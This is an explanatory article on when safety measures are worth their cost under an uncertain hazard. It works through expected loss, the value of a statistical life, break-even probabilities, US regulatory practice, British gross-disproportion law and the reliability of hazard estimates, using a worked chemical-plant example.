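# When a safety measure is worth its cost although the hazard is uncertain

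## What does it mean for a safety measure to be worth its cost?

A safety measure is spending that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as spending on flood walls, sprinkler systems, vaccine stockpiles or emergency shutdown valves. The cost is certain and immediate, but the harm may never happen. Economists weigh the two with benefit-cost analysis. They add up in money what people gain from a policy and what they give up for it, and favour the policy if the gains are larger. US presidents have required or encouraged federal agencies to work this way since the early 1980s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. One executive order requires the analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more.

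For common hazards, comparing a safety measure's cost with its benefit is mostly arithmetic. *Towards Principles and Standards for the Benefit-Cost Analysis of Safety* (Farrow and Viscusi, 2011) gives the average risk of dying on the road as an example of a well-understood probability, because statisticians can observe frequent crashes in a large population. It contrasts this risk with climate change and newly identified diseases. Data on these hazards are scarce, and estimates of the probability can differ tenfold or more, so experts can disagree about whether the same measure is worth its cost. The methods for dealing with that disagreement all build on the calculation used when the numbers are known.

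### The expected-loss rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- The hazard estimate, p, is the probability that the harm occurs in a given period, usually a year, if nobody does anything about it.
- The loss, L, is the size of the harm in money if it does occur.
- The effectiveness, r, is the fraction of the probability that the measure removes. A measure that halves the chance of an accident has an r of 0.5.
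- The cost, C, is what the measure costs over the same period.

Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year. With the measure in place the probability falls to (1 − r) × p, and the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L. The difference between the two is r × p × L, which is the harm that the measure prevents on average, and the measure pays when

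r × p × L > C.

If several accidents could happen, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by its loss and adds the results. A plant with a 1% chance of a $100 million fire and a 0.1% chance of a $2 billion explosion has an expected loss of $3 million. The explosion accounts for $2 million of that, although it is a tenth as likely as the fire.

No actual year matches this average, since the accident either happens or it doesn't. The usual defence of deciding by averages is that a government pays for many measures against many hazards and shares the cost among many people, so good and bad luck roughly cancel. Farrow and Viscusi accept this as the normal practice for public safety. They also treat "dimly understood uncertainties" the same way as precisely measured risks, once somebody has put a probability on them. They allow exceptions. A family that could lose its house in a flood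 will pay more than its average loss to insure against it. The case for departing from the average is also stronger where a harm spreads through a large connected system such as finance or public health.

### Putting deaths into the loss

Since C is in money, L has to be too, but most of the harm in a serious accident may be deaths. Economists convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, or VSL. EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, though nobody would know whose death had been prevented. The VSL is therefore $10 million. It is a price for many small reductions in risk, and EPA says explicitly that it does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

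The amount a person would pay to remove a risk is proportional to the risk only while the risk is small. In the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), a woman who would pay $1,000 to remove a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to remove one of 5 in 10,000. At that rate, removing a risk of 1 in 10 would cost her $1 million a year, which she almost certainly does not have. The department therefore rules out using a constant value of a statistical life (VSL) for much larger risks. This limit matters for hazards that threaten everybody at once.

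Most of the estimates come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills, and economists use statistical methods to separate the extra pay for danger from the effects of schooling, experience and so on. Suppose they find that each additional yearly death per 100,000 workers goes with four cents more an hour. Over a 2,000-hour year that is $80 for each worker, or $8 million across 100,000 workers, and the VSL is $8 million. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, derives the trade-off from a model of a worker who knows the risks and chooses how much safety to accept in place of pay:

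VSL = (u − v) / (πu′ + (1 − π)v′).

Here π is the probability of surviving, u is the worker's well-being if alive, and v is the value to the worker of leaving money to heirs. u′ and v′ are the amounts that one more dollar adds to u and v. The numerator is what the worker loses by dying and the denominator is the average value of an extra dollar, so the ratio expresses the loss in dollars. In this model, people trade money for safety at the same rate when they choose a job, a car or a neighbourhood. The best level of risk is generally above zero, because beyond some point additional safety costs people more than it is worth to them.

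Workers may misjudge their risks, and jobs differ in many ways besides danger. Viscusi adds that the people a policy protects may feel differently about risk from the workers in the wage data. Surveys avoid some of these problems, since the researcher can describe the risk exactly and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. But the answers are hypothetical, and the Department of Transportation notes that they have not consistently risen in proportion to the risk, although the measure assumes they do. The department relied on wage studies alone. It found fifteen that used a full census of workplace deaths, left out six, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012. It excluded two of the six because their values, about $22 million and $36 million, seemed implausibly high, so the average depends partly on the department's judgement of what values are reasonable.

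Adjusted for prices and incomes, that average is now $14.2 million in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026. For the Department of Health and Human Services, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. Fortune (2026) reports that EPA's figure was about $11.7 million before the agency stopped applying it to two major air pollutants in January 2026. The numbers are also disputed within government. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the VSL guidance it had issued two years earlier, partly because of "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits".

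Costs and harms often fall in different years, so analysts compare them by discounting, which shrinks a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a $2 billion accident thirty years from now counts as $824 million today; at 7% it counts as $263 million. Years of life can be discounted in the same way. A 40-year-old American can expect 40.7 more years, which Kearsley converts to 23.1 years at 3% and 13.7 at 7%. Those two rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 instructions to agencies. A 2023 revision replaced them with a single rate of 2%, at which the accident would count as $1.1 billion, about four times its value at 7%. The government rescinded that revision in January 2025, as Cordes (2026) recounts, and the executive order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* directed the budget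 office to bring back the 2003 version.

### A plant, a protective system and three experts

In this invented example, the costs and benefits fall in the same year, so discounting isn't needed. A chemical plant could have an accident that would kill 150 people and do $200 million of damage. At $12 million per death, a round figure a little below the current federal ones, the deaths come to $1.8 billion and the total loss to $2 billion. A protective system that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. Three experts estimate the yearly probability of the accident at 0.2%, 1% and 10%.

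| Yearly probability | Expected loss without the system | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4 million | $2 million | $20 million | −$18 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $100 million | $20 million | +$80 million |

The system loses money on the first two estimates and pays handsomely on the third. The answer changes at 2%, the break-even probability.

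The safety benefit in the table can be divided among the people at risk. Suppose 150,000 people live close enough to be in danger. On the 1% estimate, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the accident this year, and the system halves that risk. At a VSL of $12 million, this reduction is worth $60 to each resident, or $9 million in total, and the avoided damage adds $1 million. The residents would be getting $10 million in benefits for $20 million. On the 10% estimate, the same protection is worth $600 to each resident, which is far more in total than the system costs.

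The residents do not pay for the system, however. "Worth its cost" here means worth it to everyone affected, taken together. Benefit-cost analysis compares those totals, so a policy can pass even if some people only lose by it. For that reason, EPA describes the test as one consideration among several. If the plant's owners counted only the $200 million of damage and no liability for the deaths, they would turn the system down even at 10%, since it would save them $10 million a year for $20 million.

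### Which number is in doubt?

Any of the three terms on the benefit side can be uncertain, but in this example they matter to very different degrees. The experts' probabilities span a factor of fifty, while the federal range for the VSL, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, spans a factor of a little over three. Across that VSL range, the loss varies from $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, and none of the three verdicts changes. The number of deaths could matter more. If the accident killed 1,500 people instead of 150, the system would be worth its cost at a probability of 1%.

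Doubts about the system's effectiveness matter less than doubts about the hazard. On the 1% estimate, even a system that removed the whole risk would prevent $20 million of harm a year, which just equals its cost. On the 10% estimate, the system is worth its cost if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. An engineer's report on how well the system works would therefore be unlikely to settle the experts' disagreement, though such a report might be the first thing to commission for a measure whose hazard is better known.

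A regulator can also respond to an uncertain term by leaving it out. In a January 2026 rule on emissions from combustion turbines, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that its usual comparison of costs with monetized benefits conveyed more certainty than it should. EPA said it would keep counting the emissions themselves while it looked for other techniques. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They add that compliance costs are also uncertain, and that the turbine analysis discussed this uncertainty in six lines. An opinion article in Mother Jones, *Trump’s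 EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), describes the agency extending the treatment to other pollutants by August while still counting costs.

Leaving an effect out of a comparison of costs and benefits treats it as zero. If the plant's analysts left out the 150 deaths because nobody can value them exactly, only the $200 million of damage would remain, and the system would not be worth its cost on any of the three experts' estimates. EPA has a point about false precision, which Farrow and Viscusi also warn against, but analysts can show the uncertainty by giving a range, as Kearsley does for the VSL, without deciding the matter in advance.

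### Robustly worth its cost

When the inputs are ranges, a decision-maker can apply a stricter standard than the expected-loss rule. A measure is *robustly* worth its cost if r × p × L exceeds C for every estimate in a stated plausible set, not only the central one. The benefit rises with the probability, the loss and the measure's effectiveness, so it is enough to test the lowest plausible values of all three together. This test can be harsh, because the lowest values may form a combination that no single expert believes.

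If the three probabilities are the plausible set and the other numbers stay fixed, the system prevents between $2 million of harm a year, at 0.2%, and $100 million, at 10%. It would be robustly worth its cost at any price below $2 million and a bad purchase at any price above $100 million, whichever expert was right. Between those prices the verdict depends on which expert one believes, and the actual price of $20 million is well within that range.

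The standard's usefulness depends on which estimates are in the set. A fourth expert who put the probability at 0.01% would lower the robust price to $100,000 a year, even without showing that the other three were wrong. If the set included a probability of zero, no measure that costs anything could pass. The system may be worth its cost even if it fails the test, because it saves seven or eight lives a year on average if the 10% estimate is right.

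The plant still has to decide, and the obvious ways of reducing three estimates to one give opposite answers. At the middle estimate of 1%, the system loses $10 million a year. At the average of about 3.7%, it gains $17 million. The expected-loss rule works with either number and gives no reason to prefer one.

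## How wrong can the estimates be before the answer changes?

The protective system saves money if the probability of an accident is above 2% and loses money if it is below, so the plant only needs to know which side of 2% the probability is on, not its exact value. In break-even analysis, the analyst calculates this threshold before considering the experts' estimates.

### The break-even probability

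The yearly net benefit of a measure is r × p × L − C. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (r × L).

The system costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a $2 billion loss, so the break-even probability p* is $20 million divided by $1 billion, or 2% a year. p* doesn't depend on the experts' estimates. Dividing each estimate by 2% gives its break-even margin. The 10% estimate has a margin of 5, so the system would still be worth its cost if that expert were overstating the hazard almost fivefold. The 1% estimate has a margin of 0.5, so the true probability would have to be twice that estimate for the system to break even. The 0.2% estimate has a margin of 0.1, so the true probability would have to be ten times that estimate.

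The margin is also the ratio of benefit to cost, which is $100 million to $20 million on the 10% estimate. Since r, p and L are multiplied together, the same percentage error in any of them has the same effect. With a margin of 5, the system would therefore still break even if the loss were a fifth as large as expected, or if it removed 10% of the risk instead of 50%. The margin doesn't measure how likely an error of that size is. A fivefold error would be extraordinary in an estimate of road deaths, but the plant's experts differ by a factor of fifty, and how far to trust such estimates is a separate problem.

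### When two inputs are wrong together

The 2% figure assumes that the estimates of the loss and the effectiveness are right. If the system halves the risk, it is worth its cost whenever p × L exceeds $40 million, whether the accident is likely and small or unlikely and large. The break-even probabilities for other combinations of loss and effectiveness, at the same $20 million cost, are as follows.

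| Loss | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | 4% | 2.2% |
| $2 billion | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

An expert who puts the hazard at 1% should reject the system if the accident would cost $2 billion and buy it if the accident would cost $10 billion.

Analysts usually test a result by changing one input and holding the others at their best estimates. This can make a decision look much safer than it is. At the 10% estimate, the system prevents $100 million of harm a year. If it removes only 20% of the risk, it still prevents $40 million. If the loss is only $600 million, it prevents $30 million. Both figures are above the $20 million cost, so an analyst who tested each change separately would conclude that the system is worth its cost. But if both changes are true, the system prevents only $12 million, which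 is less than it costs.

Several smaller errors can combine to produce the same result. If the analyst has overstated the probability, the loss and the effectiveness by a factor of 1.5 each, and understated the cost by the same factor, the errors multiply to a factor of just over 5, which is enough to eliminate the margin on the 10% estimate.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the inputs are related. Suppose half of all accidents at the plant would cost $400 million and half $3.6 billion, so the average is still $2 billion. Suppose also that the system prevents 90% of the small accidents but only 10% of the large ones, so it still prevents 50% overall. At a 10% yearly probability of an accident, the expected harm prevented each year falls from $100 million to $36 million, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to 5.6%.

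Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies, advises looking for "switch points", the values at which the estimated net benefit changes sign (quoted in Sunstein 2014, *The Limits of Quantification*). The circular says that analysts usually vary one assumption at a time but can also vary several together, and it requires a formal analysis of the uncertainty for rules above $1 billion a year. It also warns that simulation software often treats inputs as independent by default.

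### The threshold test in US regulation

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has been in force again since February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The circular calls break-even analysis a threshold test and recommends it where an agency cannot put a money value on important benefits. The agency then asks how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. This uses the same equation as for the plant, solved for a different unknown. The National Academies' *Methods and Limitations of Regulatory Assessment* (2018) places the test third in the budget office's order of preference, after full benefit-cost analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis, in which an agency works out the cost of reaching a set target.

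When the Department of Justice wrote standards to reduce rape in prisons, it had estimates of the harm done by each assault but not of how many assaults the standards would prevent. It calculated that the rule's benefits would match its costs if it prevented 1,671 of about 260,000 assaults a year, or 0.6%. Sunstein broadly approves, but says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. That threshold looks low, but a rule that changed nothing in practice would not meet it.

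The units an agency chooses can also affect how large the break-even value seems. For one part of a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the same department divided a yearly net cost of $19.14 million by 8.7 million uses and got a break-even value of $2.20 per use. Sunstein objects to dividing the cost into such small units. At $2 a visit, the total for an employee who goes twice a day for 300 working days is $1,200 a year, which is not a trivial sum.

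The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for much of its regulation against terrorism. For a proposed programme to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also be made into explosives, it compared the programme's cost with the damage and deaths from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing to calculate how often such attacks would have to happen for the programme to be worth its cost. The National Academies point out that this method avoids estimating benefits but doesn't supply the missing information. Attacks are rare and vary greatly, and an attacker who can't get the fertilizer may use a vehicle or a gun instead. This substitution lowers r, so an agency that assumes every prevented bombing is a prevented attack will set the break-even frequency too low.

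In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the same reasoning to US homeland security as a whole. They estimated that yearly spending had risen by about $75 billion since the September 2001 attacks. They calculated that if this extra spending prevented 45% of the losses from terrorism, breaking even would require 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise succeed and do $100 million of damage each, or 167 that would do $1 billion each. They concluded that the spending was excessive.

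The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the attack. On the same assumptions, the spending breaks even against a little under one $200 billion attack a year, or against about a 3% yearly chance of a $5 trillion attack. So the spending will seem absurd to someone who thinks mainly of car bombs, but may not to someone who thinks mainly of a nuclear weapon in a city. Defenders of the spending can fairly add that nobody observes the attacks it deters, and that fear and disruption add to the loss. These are reasons to use a larger p or L, and the calculation shows how much larger they would have to be. The calculation also treats the $75 billion as one purchase, though some of the programmes it funds could be well worth their cost even if the total isn't.

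### The rear-visibility camera rule

In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in all vehicles sold after 2018, mainly to stop drivers from reversing over people they couldn't see. By the department's own figures, the rule failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. Sunstein reports costs of $546 million to $620 million, perhaps as much as $924 million, against benefits of $265 million to $396 million, with a high estimate of $595 million. He puts the shortfall at around $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions.

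The department went ahead because of benefits it had not put a dollar value on. Many of the victims are very young children, and sometimes the driver is the child's parent. Older and disabled people are also at particular risk, and a camera makes parking easier. The department did not say how much these benefits would have to be worth to justify going ahead, so Sunstein tried to work it out.

He began with convenience. If the easier driving a camera provides is worth $30 per car, he says, the total is $180 million, which nearly closes the gap. But his draft multiplies the $30 by 60,000 cars, which gives only $1.8 million. A total of $180 million requires six million cars, which is plausible because Americans buy more than 12 million a year and some already have cameras. At that number, convenience alone would cover a $200 million shortfall if it were worth about $33 per car.

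He then considered higher values for children's lives. Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, double the federal figure at the time, which would add $45 million to the rule's estimated benefits. A value of $27 million would add $90 million. These sums imply that the rule saves about five young children a year. If convenience is not counted as a benefit, each of those lives would have to be valued at about $49 million for the rule to break even.

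The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on the benefits for parking, although the most moving arguments for it concern children. The $30 figure is awkward because, as Sunstein notes, a camera cost about $45 on many cars and many buyers did not seem willing to pay that. He suggests they may not have known how useful a camera would be until they had one, but in that case $30 is hard to defend as a lower bound. The rule looks defensible, though less clearly than Sunstein concludes, and a critic can at least use the break-even figures to see what to dispute.

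A Department of Transportation rule that took effect in May 2026 requires the department to explain why a regulation is warranted if its costs exceed its benefits, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026). A list of unpriced benefits might satisfy that requirement, but a figure of $33 per car would be easier to check.

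### Can officials judge which side of the line they are on?

From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He wants agencies to use break-even analysis whenever they can't quantify the benefits, and he offers three ways to keep them from presenting a hunch as formal analysis.

- An agency can look for bounds. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are at least $200 million, nobody has to know how much larger they are.
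- It can compare an unpriced benefit with one that already has a price. EPA, for example, has valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000.
- Failing both, it can offer a conditional justification, which states what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost.

In the reply *Breaking Bad* (2014), Berkeley law professor Farber doubts that upper and lower bounds are much easier to judge than the quantity itself. Agencies turn to break-even analysis because they know too little to give a single estimate, and the same ignorance affects the bounds they set. Officials who think alike may dismiss outside views, and an agency that has approved similar projects for years without a disaster may come to treat a small risk as no risk. Farber's examples of what agencies failed to foresee include deep-water oil blowouts and a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns.

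A case from offshore oil supports his point, and the doubtful number there was the effectiveness of the safety measure. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Commission proposed safety case regulation, under which operators must show regulators how they will control their major hazards. The Commission's analysis assumed that this would halve the cost of major accidents and found that the benefits exceeded the costs, but not by much. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, traces the 50% to a fall in injury and death rates in Britain after similar rules began there in 1992. He argues that injury rates mostly reflect how well a company handles everyday dangers, and that companies with very low injury rates have gone on to have catastrophic accidents.

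Data on disasters didn't settle the question either. British and Norwegian waters had two accidents with large loss of life in the 1980s and none in the following 25 years, and an expert Hopkins consulted considered these numbers far too small to rely on. Serious leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to disasters, fell by at least half in Britain. Hopkins thinks this is evidence of some reduction in the risk but not of a particular percentage. Such evidence could be enough to justify a measure with a large break-even margin. The Commission's margin was modest, so it needed to know whether the reduction was nearer to 50% or 20%, and nobody could say which.

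Farber's objection to bounds is strong when the break-even probability falls inside the plausible range, as it does at the plant, but much weaker when it falls far outside. If the experts' estimates ran from 6% to 30%, the lowest could be almost three times the true probability and the system would still be worth its cost. Estimates that were too low would not change the decision either. Break-even analysis also requires less information than a pair of bounds, because someone can be confident that the probability is above 2% without knowing how high it might be.

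### A hazard that is probably too small

Farber's second objection is about what he calls tail risks. The most likely level of harm may be well below the break-even point, with a small chance that it is far above it. An official who asks only whether the harm will *probably* exceed break-even will then reject a measure worth having.

Suppose the plant's managers are 80% confident that the true yearly probability is 1% and 20% confident that it is 10%. They think the probability is probably below the 2% break-even point, but their average estimate is 2.8%. At that average, the system prevents an expected $28 million of harm a year and costs $20 million. It would break even if they were only about 11% confident in the higher figure.

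Uncertainty about the loss works the same way. Suppose an accident would usually cost $2 billion but has a 1 in 20 chance of spreading to a neighbouring town and costing $100 billion. The average loss is then $6.9 billion, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.6%. An analyst who used the most likely loss would have put the break-even probability at 2% and rejected the system, because the estimated probability of an accident is only 1%. If the tail of the loss distribution is heavy enough, extreme outcomes can dominate the average, which creates further problems for the calculation.

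This objection applies to a common misuse of the method. When the other inputs are fixed, the net benefit rises in a straight line with the probability, so p* should be compared with the average of all the probabilities the decision-maker thinks possible, weighted by how likely each is. Asking whether the probability is likely to be above 2% tests the median instead. Often, though, nobody can assign those weights. Farber would then switch to rules that give explicit weight to the best and worst cases, though he says these rules agree with break-even analysis when every plausible outcome is on the same side of the break-even point.

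### Comparisons and conditions

Farber is sceptical of Sunstein's comparisons too. Sunstein thinks it would be extravagant to value a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. Farber replies that a slightly cleaner bay could easily be worth $9 million, the value of a statistical life at the time, to the people who fish in it. The $9 million only reflects what workers accept for taking small risks, so it doesn't cap other kinds of value. He also shows that reframing the question can easily change the answer. If people would pay the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of pollution out of a lake, then stopping ten factories that each discharge 12,000 gallons a day would be worth more than $9 million a year.

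Farber has the stronger argument when the two things being compared are as different as lakes and lives. Comparisons are safer when both values measure the same kind of thing, such as what people would pay to lower their own risk of each of two illnesses. An official who knows EPA's value for a heart attack has a reasonable starting point for valuing a stroke.

Conditional justification is the weakest of Sunstein's three suggestions for reaching a decision, and he largely admits it. If an agency can't say how much a $500 million rule would reduce the risk of a financial crisis, going ahead amounts to choosing precaution or trusting a hunch. He values stating the conditions because other people can test them later. For example, an agency might say that the system is worth its cost if the yearly probability of an accident is above 2%. Among 100 similar plants, a 2% probability would mean about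 two accidents a year, so ten years without any would be strong evidence that the probability is lower.

Farber also complains that a pass-or-fail test discourages agencies from looking for something better than their current proposal. Several commenters on the prison standards asked for stricter ones because the draft had passed so easily. The Department of Justice declined, for reasons Farber finds dubious, although a presidential order directs agencies to choose the option with the largest net benefit.

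Suppose the plant could instead install a larger system that costs $60 million a year and removes 80% of the risk. On the 10% estimate, it prevents $160 million of harm, for a net benefit of $100 million, compared with $80 million for the original system. To see how far this result depends on the estimate, the managers can apply the break-even test to the upgrade alone. The upgrade costs an extra $40 million and removes another 30% of the original risk, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 6.7%. Between 2% and 6.7%, the smaller system is the better choice, which the managers would miss if they only compared each system with having none.

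Farber also objects that Sunstein cites no experiment showing that people make better choices when they use break-even analysis, and no follow-up study showing that rules which passed the test turned out to be worth their cost. This objection is harder to answer. The argument for the method is that it makes the disputed number visible, but this is an advantage over a list of unpriced benefits only if someone goes on to examine the number.

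### Gross disproportion in British law

British safety law requires an employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as making them as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The employer must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a cost slightly above the benefit doesn't justify leaving it out.

The principle comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell on him, and the Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could avoid liability by showing that these were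 grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

The judgment gave no number, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has never adopted a fixed formula. A common reference point is the evidence the Executive gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. The Executive suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they could reach about twice the benefits where the risk was low and about ten times where it was high.

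With a multiple of m, a precaution is compulsory when it costs no more than m × r × p × L, so the break-even probability is divided by m. For the plant's system, that probability falls from 2% to 0.67% with a multiple of three and to 0.2% with a multiple of ten. With a multiple of three, the 1% estimate would require the plant to install the system, although it costs twice what it is expected to save. With a multiple of ten, even the lowest of the experts' estimates would be just high enough to require installation.

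To some extent, this works as a margin for uncertainty. Regulators who base their calculations on a middle or most likely estimate will tend to understate hazards with a long upper tail. The average of the plant's three estimates is 3.7 times the middle one, so multiplying the middle estimate by about four would give the same answer as using the average. The law also puts the burden of proof on the employer, so doubt about the hazard counts against leaving the precaution out.

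But the multiple doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is. If decades of records had established the plant's hazard at 0.2%, a multiple of ten would still require spending $20 million a year to prevent $2 million of harm, and the money might save more people elsewhere. If the analyst had already used the average, tail included, applying the multiple would count the tail twice. A multiple of ten is also too small for some disputes, such as the one over the plant, where experts differ by a factor of fifty. The Sizewell figures rise with the level of risk, which suggests they are meant to give extra protection to people who already face a lot of danger. Fairness to those people may be a good reason to pay more than the expected benefit, but it applies just as well when the risk is known exactly.

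### Automatic Train Protection

The best-known British test of the rule concerned Automatic Train Protection, equipment that brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash, which killed 35 people, recommended it for the national network, although it would not have prevented that crash, which was caused by faulty signal wiring. British Rail tried the equipment on two routes and in 1994 estimated that fitting it everywhere would cost well over £10 million for each death avoided. The government then valued preventing a death on the roads at less than £1 million, and in 1995 it accepted that the cost could not be justified.

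Cost per death avoided is another form of the break-even test. If the 1% estimate is right, the chemical plant's system saves an average of 0.75 lives a year, at a cost of about $27 million per life before counting any damage avoided. An analyst compares this cost with the value of a statistical life or, under the British rule, with some multiple of it. The train system's cost per death avoided was more than ten times the road figure, so it failed the test even with the largest of the Sizewell multiples.

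After the decision, seven people died in a crash at Southall in 1997 and 31 in another at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Both crashes happened after a driver passed a red signal, and working Automatic Train Protection would very probably have prevented them. They did not prove that the decision had been wrong, although many people thought they did, because British Rail's estimate already allowed for some crashes of this kind. For the system to be worth its cost at the value used for road safety, the true number of preventable deaths would have had to be more than ten times higher than estimated. Two crashes in two years are a good reason to raise an estimate, but they are too few to show an error of that size.

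A better objection to comparing the full system only with doing nothing was that a simpler device existed. The Train Protection and Warning System could stop trains at the most dangerous signals and provide much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Regulations made in August 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, required the railway to install it. After that, the case for the full system depended on the crashes that the cheaper one would miss. Because these were fewer, each death avoided would cost even more than in the estimate the government had already turned down.

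## How far can the hazard estimates themselves be trusted?

A break-even margin of 5 leaves room for a fivefold error in the hazard estimate. Whether an error that large is likely depends on where the estimate came from. Estimates for rare harms usually come from accident records, fault trees, scientific models and expert judgement.

### Where the numbers come from

Accident records are the best source when they are long enough. About 150 plant-years without an accident would be good evidence that the yearly probability is below the chemical plant's 2% break-even point, because at 2% a run that long has only a 1 in 20 chance. Equally good evidence that the probability is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 accident-free plant-years. Both figures assume that the plants in the record resemble the one in question, but older plants may have had different equipment and managers. For a harm that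 has never happened, there are no past accidents from which to estimate a rate.

When records are too short, engineers often draw a fault tree, which breaks the accident down into smaller failures with better-known probabilities. Suppose a reaction at the plant has a 20% chance of overheating each year, and the backup cooling and the relief valve each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the yearly probability of an accident is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If the valve fails half the time when the cooling has failed, because both use the same power supply, the probability rises to 1%. If half of all overheatings start with a power cut that disables both, it is about 10%. The plant's three experts could agree about every component and still give estimates that differ by a factor of fifty, because they disagree about how the failures are connected. A fault tree also omits any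 route to the accident that the engineers didn't think of.

Scientific models can cover events that have never happened, but they can also leave out something important. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman.

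Expert judgement fills the gaps that the other methods leave. People who forecast global catastrophes may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) names this slow feedback as one of the field's main difficulties. Answers can also depend on how the question is put. In a public survey discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people gave estimates of the probability of human extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. The odds version seems to have included examples of very rare events, so the format alone may not explain the drop. One employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the effect was probably smaller among the experts and experienced forecasters the institute works with, but added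 that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion has assumed that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and his co-authors, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

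P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument holds, which is about one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the probability of disaster would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one in ten million, to the probability of disaster. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Better calculations within the same argument would hardly help, because reducing the one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 1%.

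To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

A hazard estimate can be wrong because the underlying theory or the model built on it is inadequate, or because the calculations are incorrect. The predicted yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because the model failed. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory failed, since physicists of his day didn't know that radioactive decay heats the planet. If an analyst is 99.9% sure of the theory and 99% sure of each of the other two, the argument still has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

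The evidence on error rates in safety reports is indirect, because it comes from other kinds of work. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors would not change a paper's conclusion, and hospital staff work in more of a hurry than the physicists who write safety reports. On the other hand, many flawed papers are never retracted. Overall, the evidence makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety report plausible.

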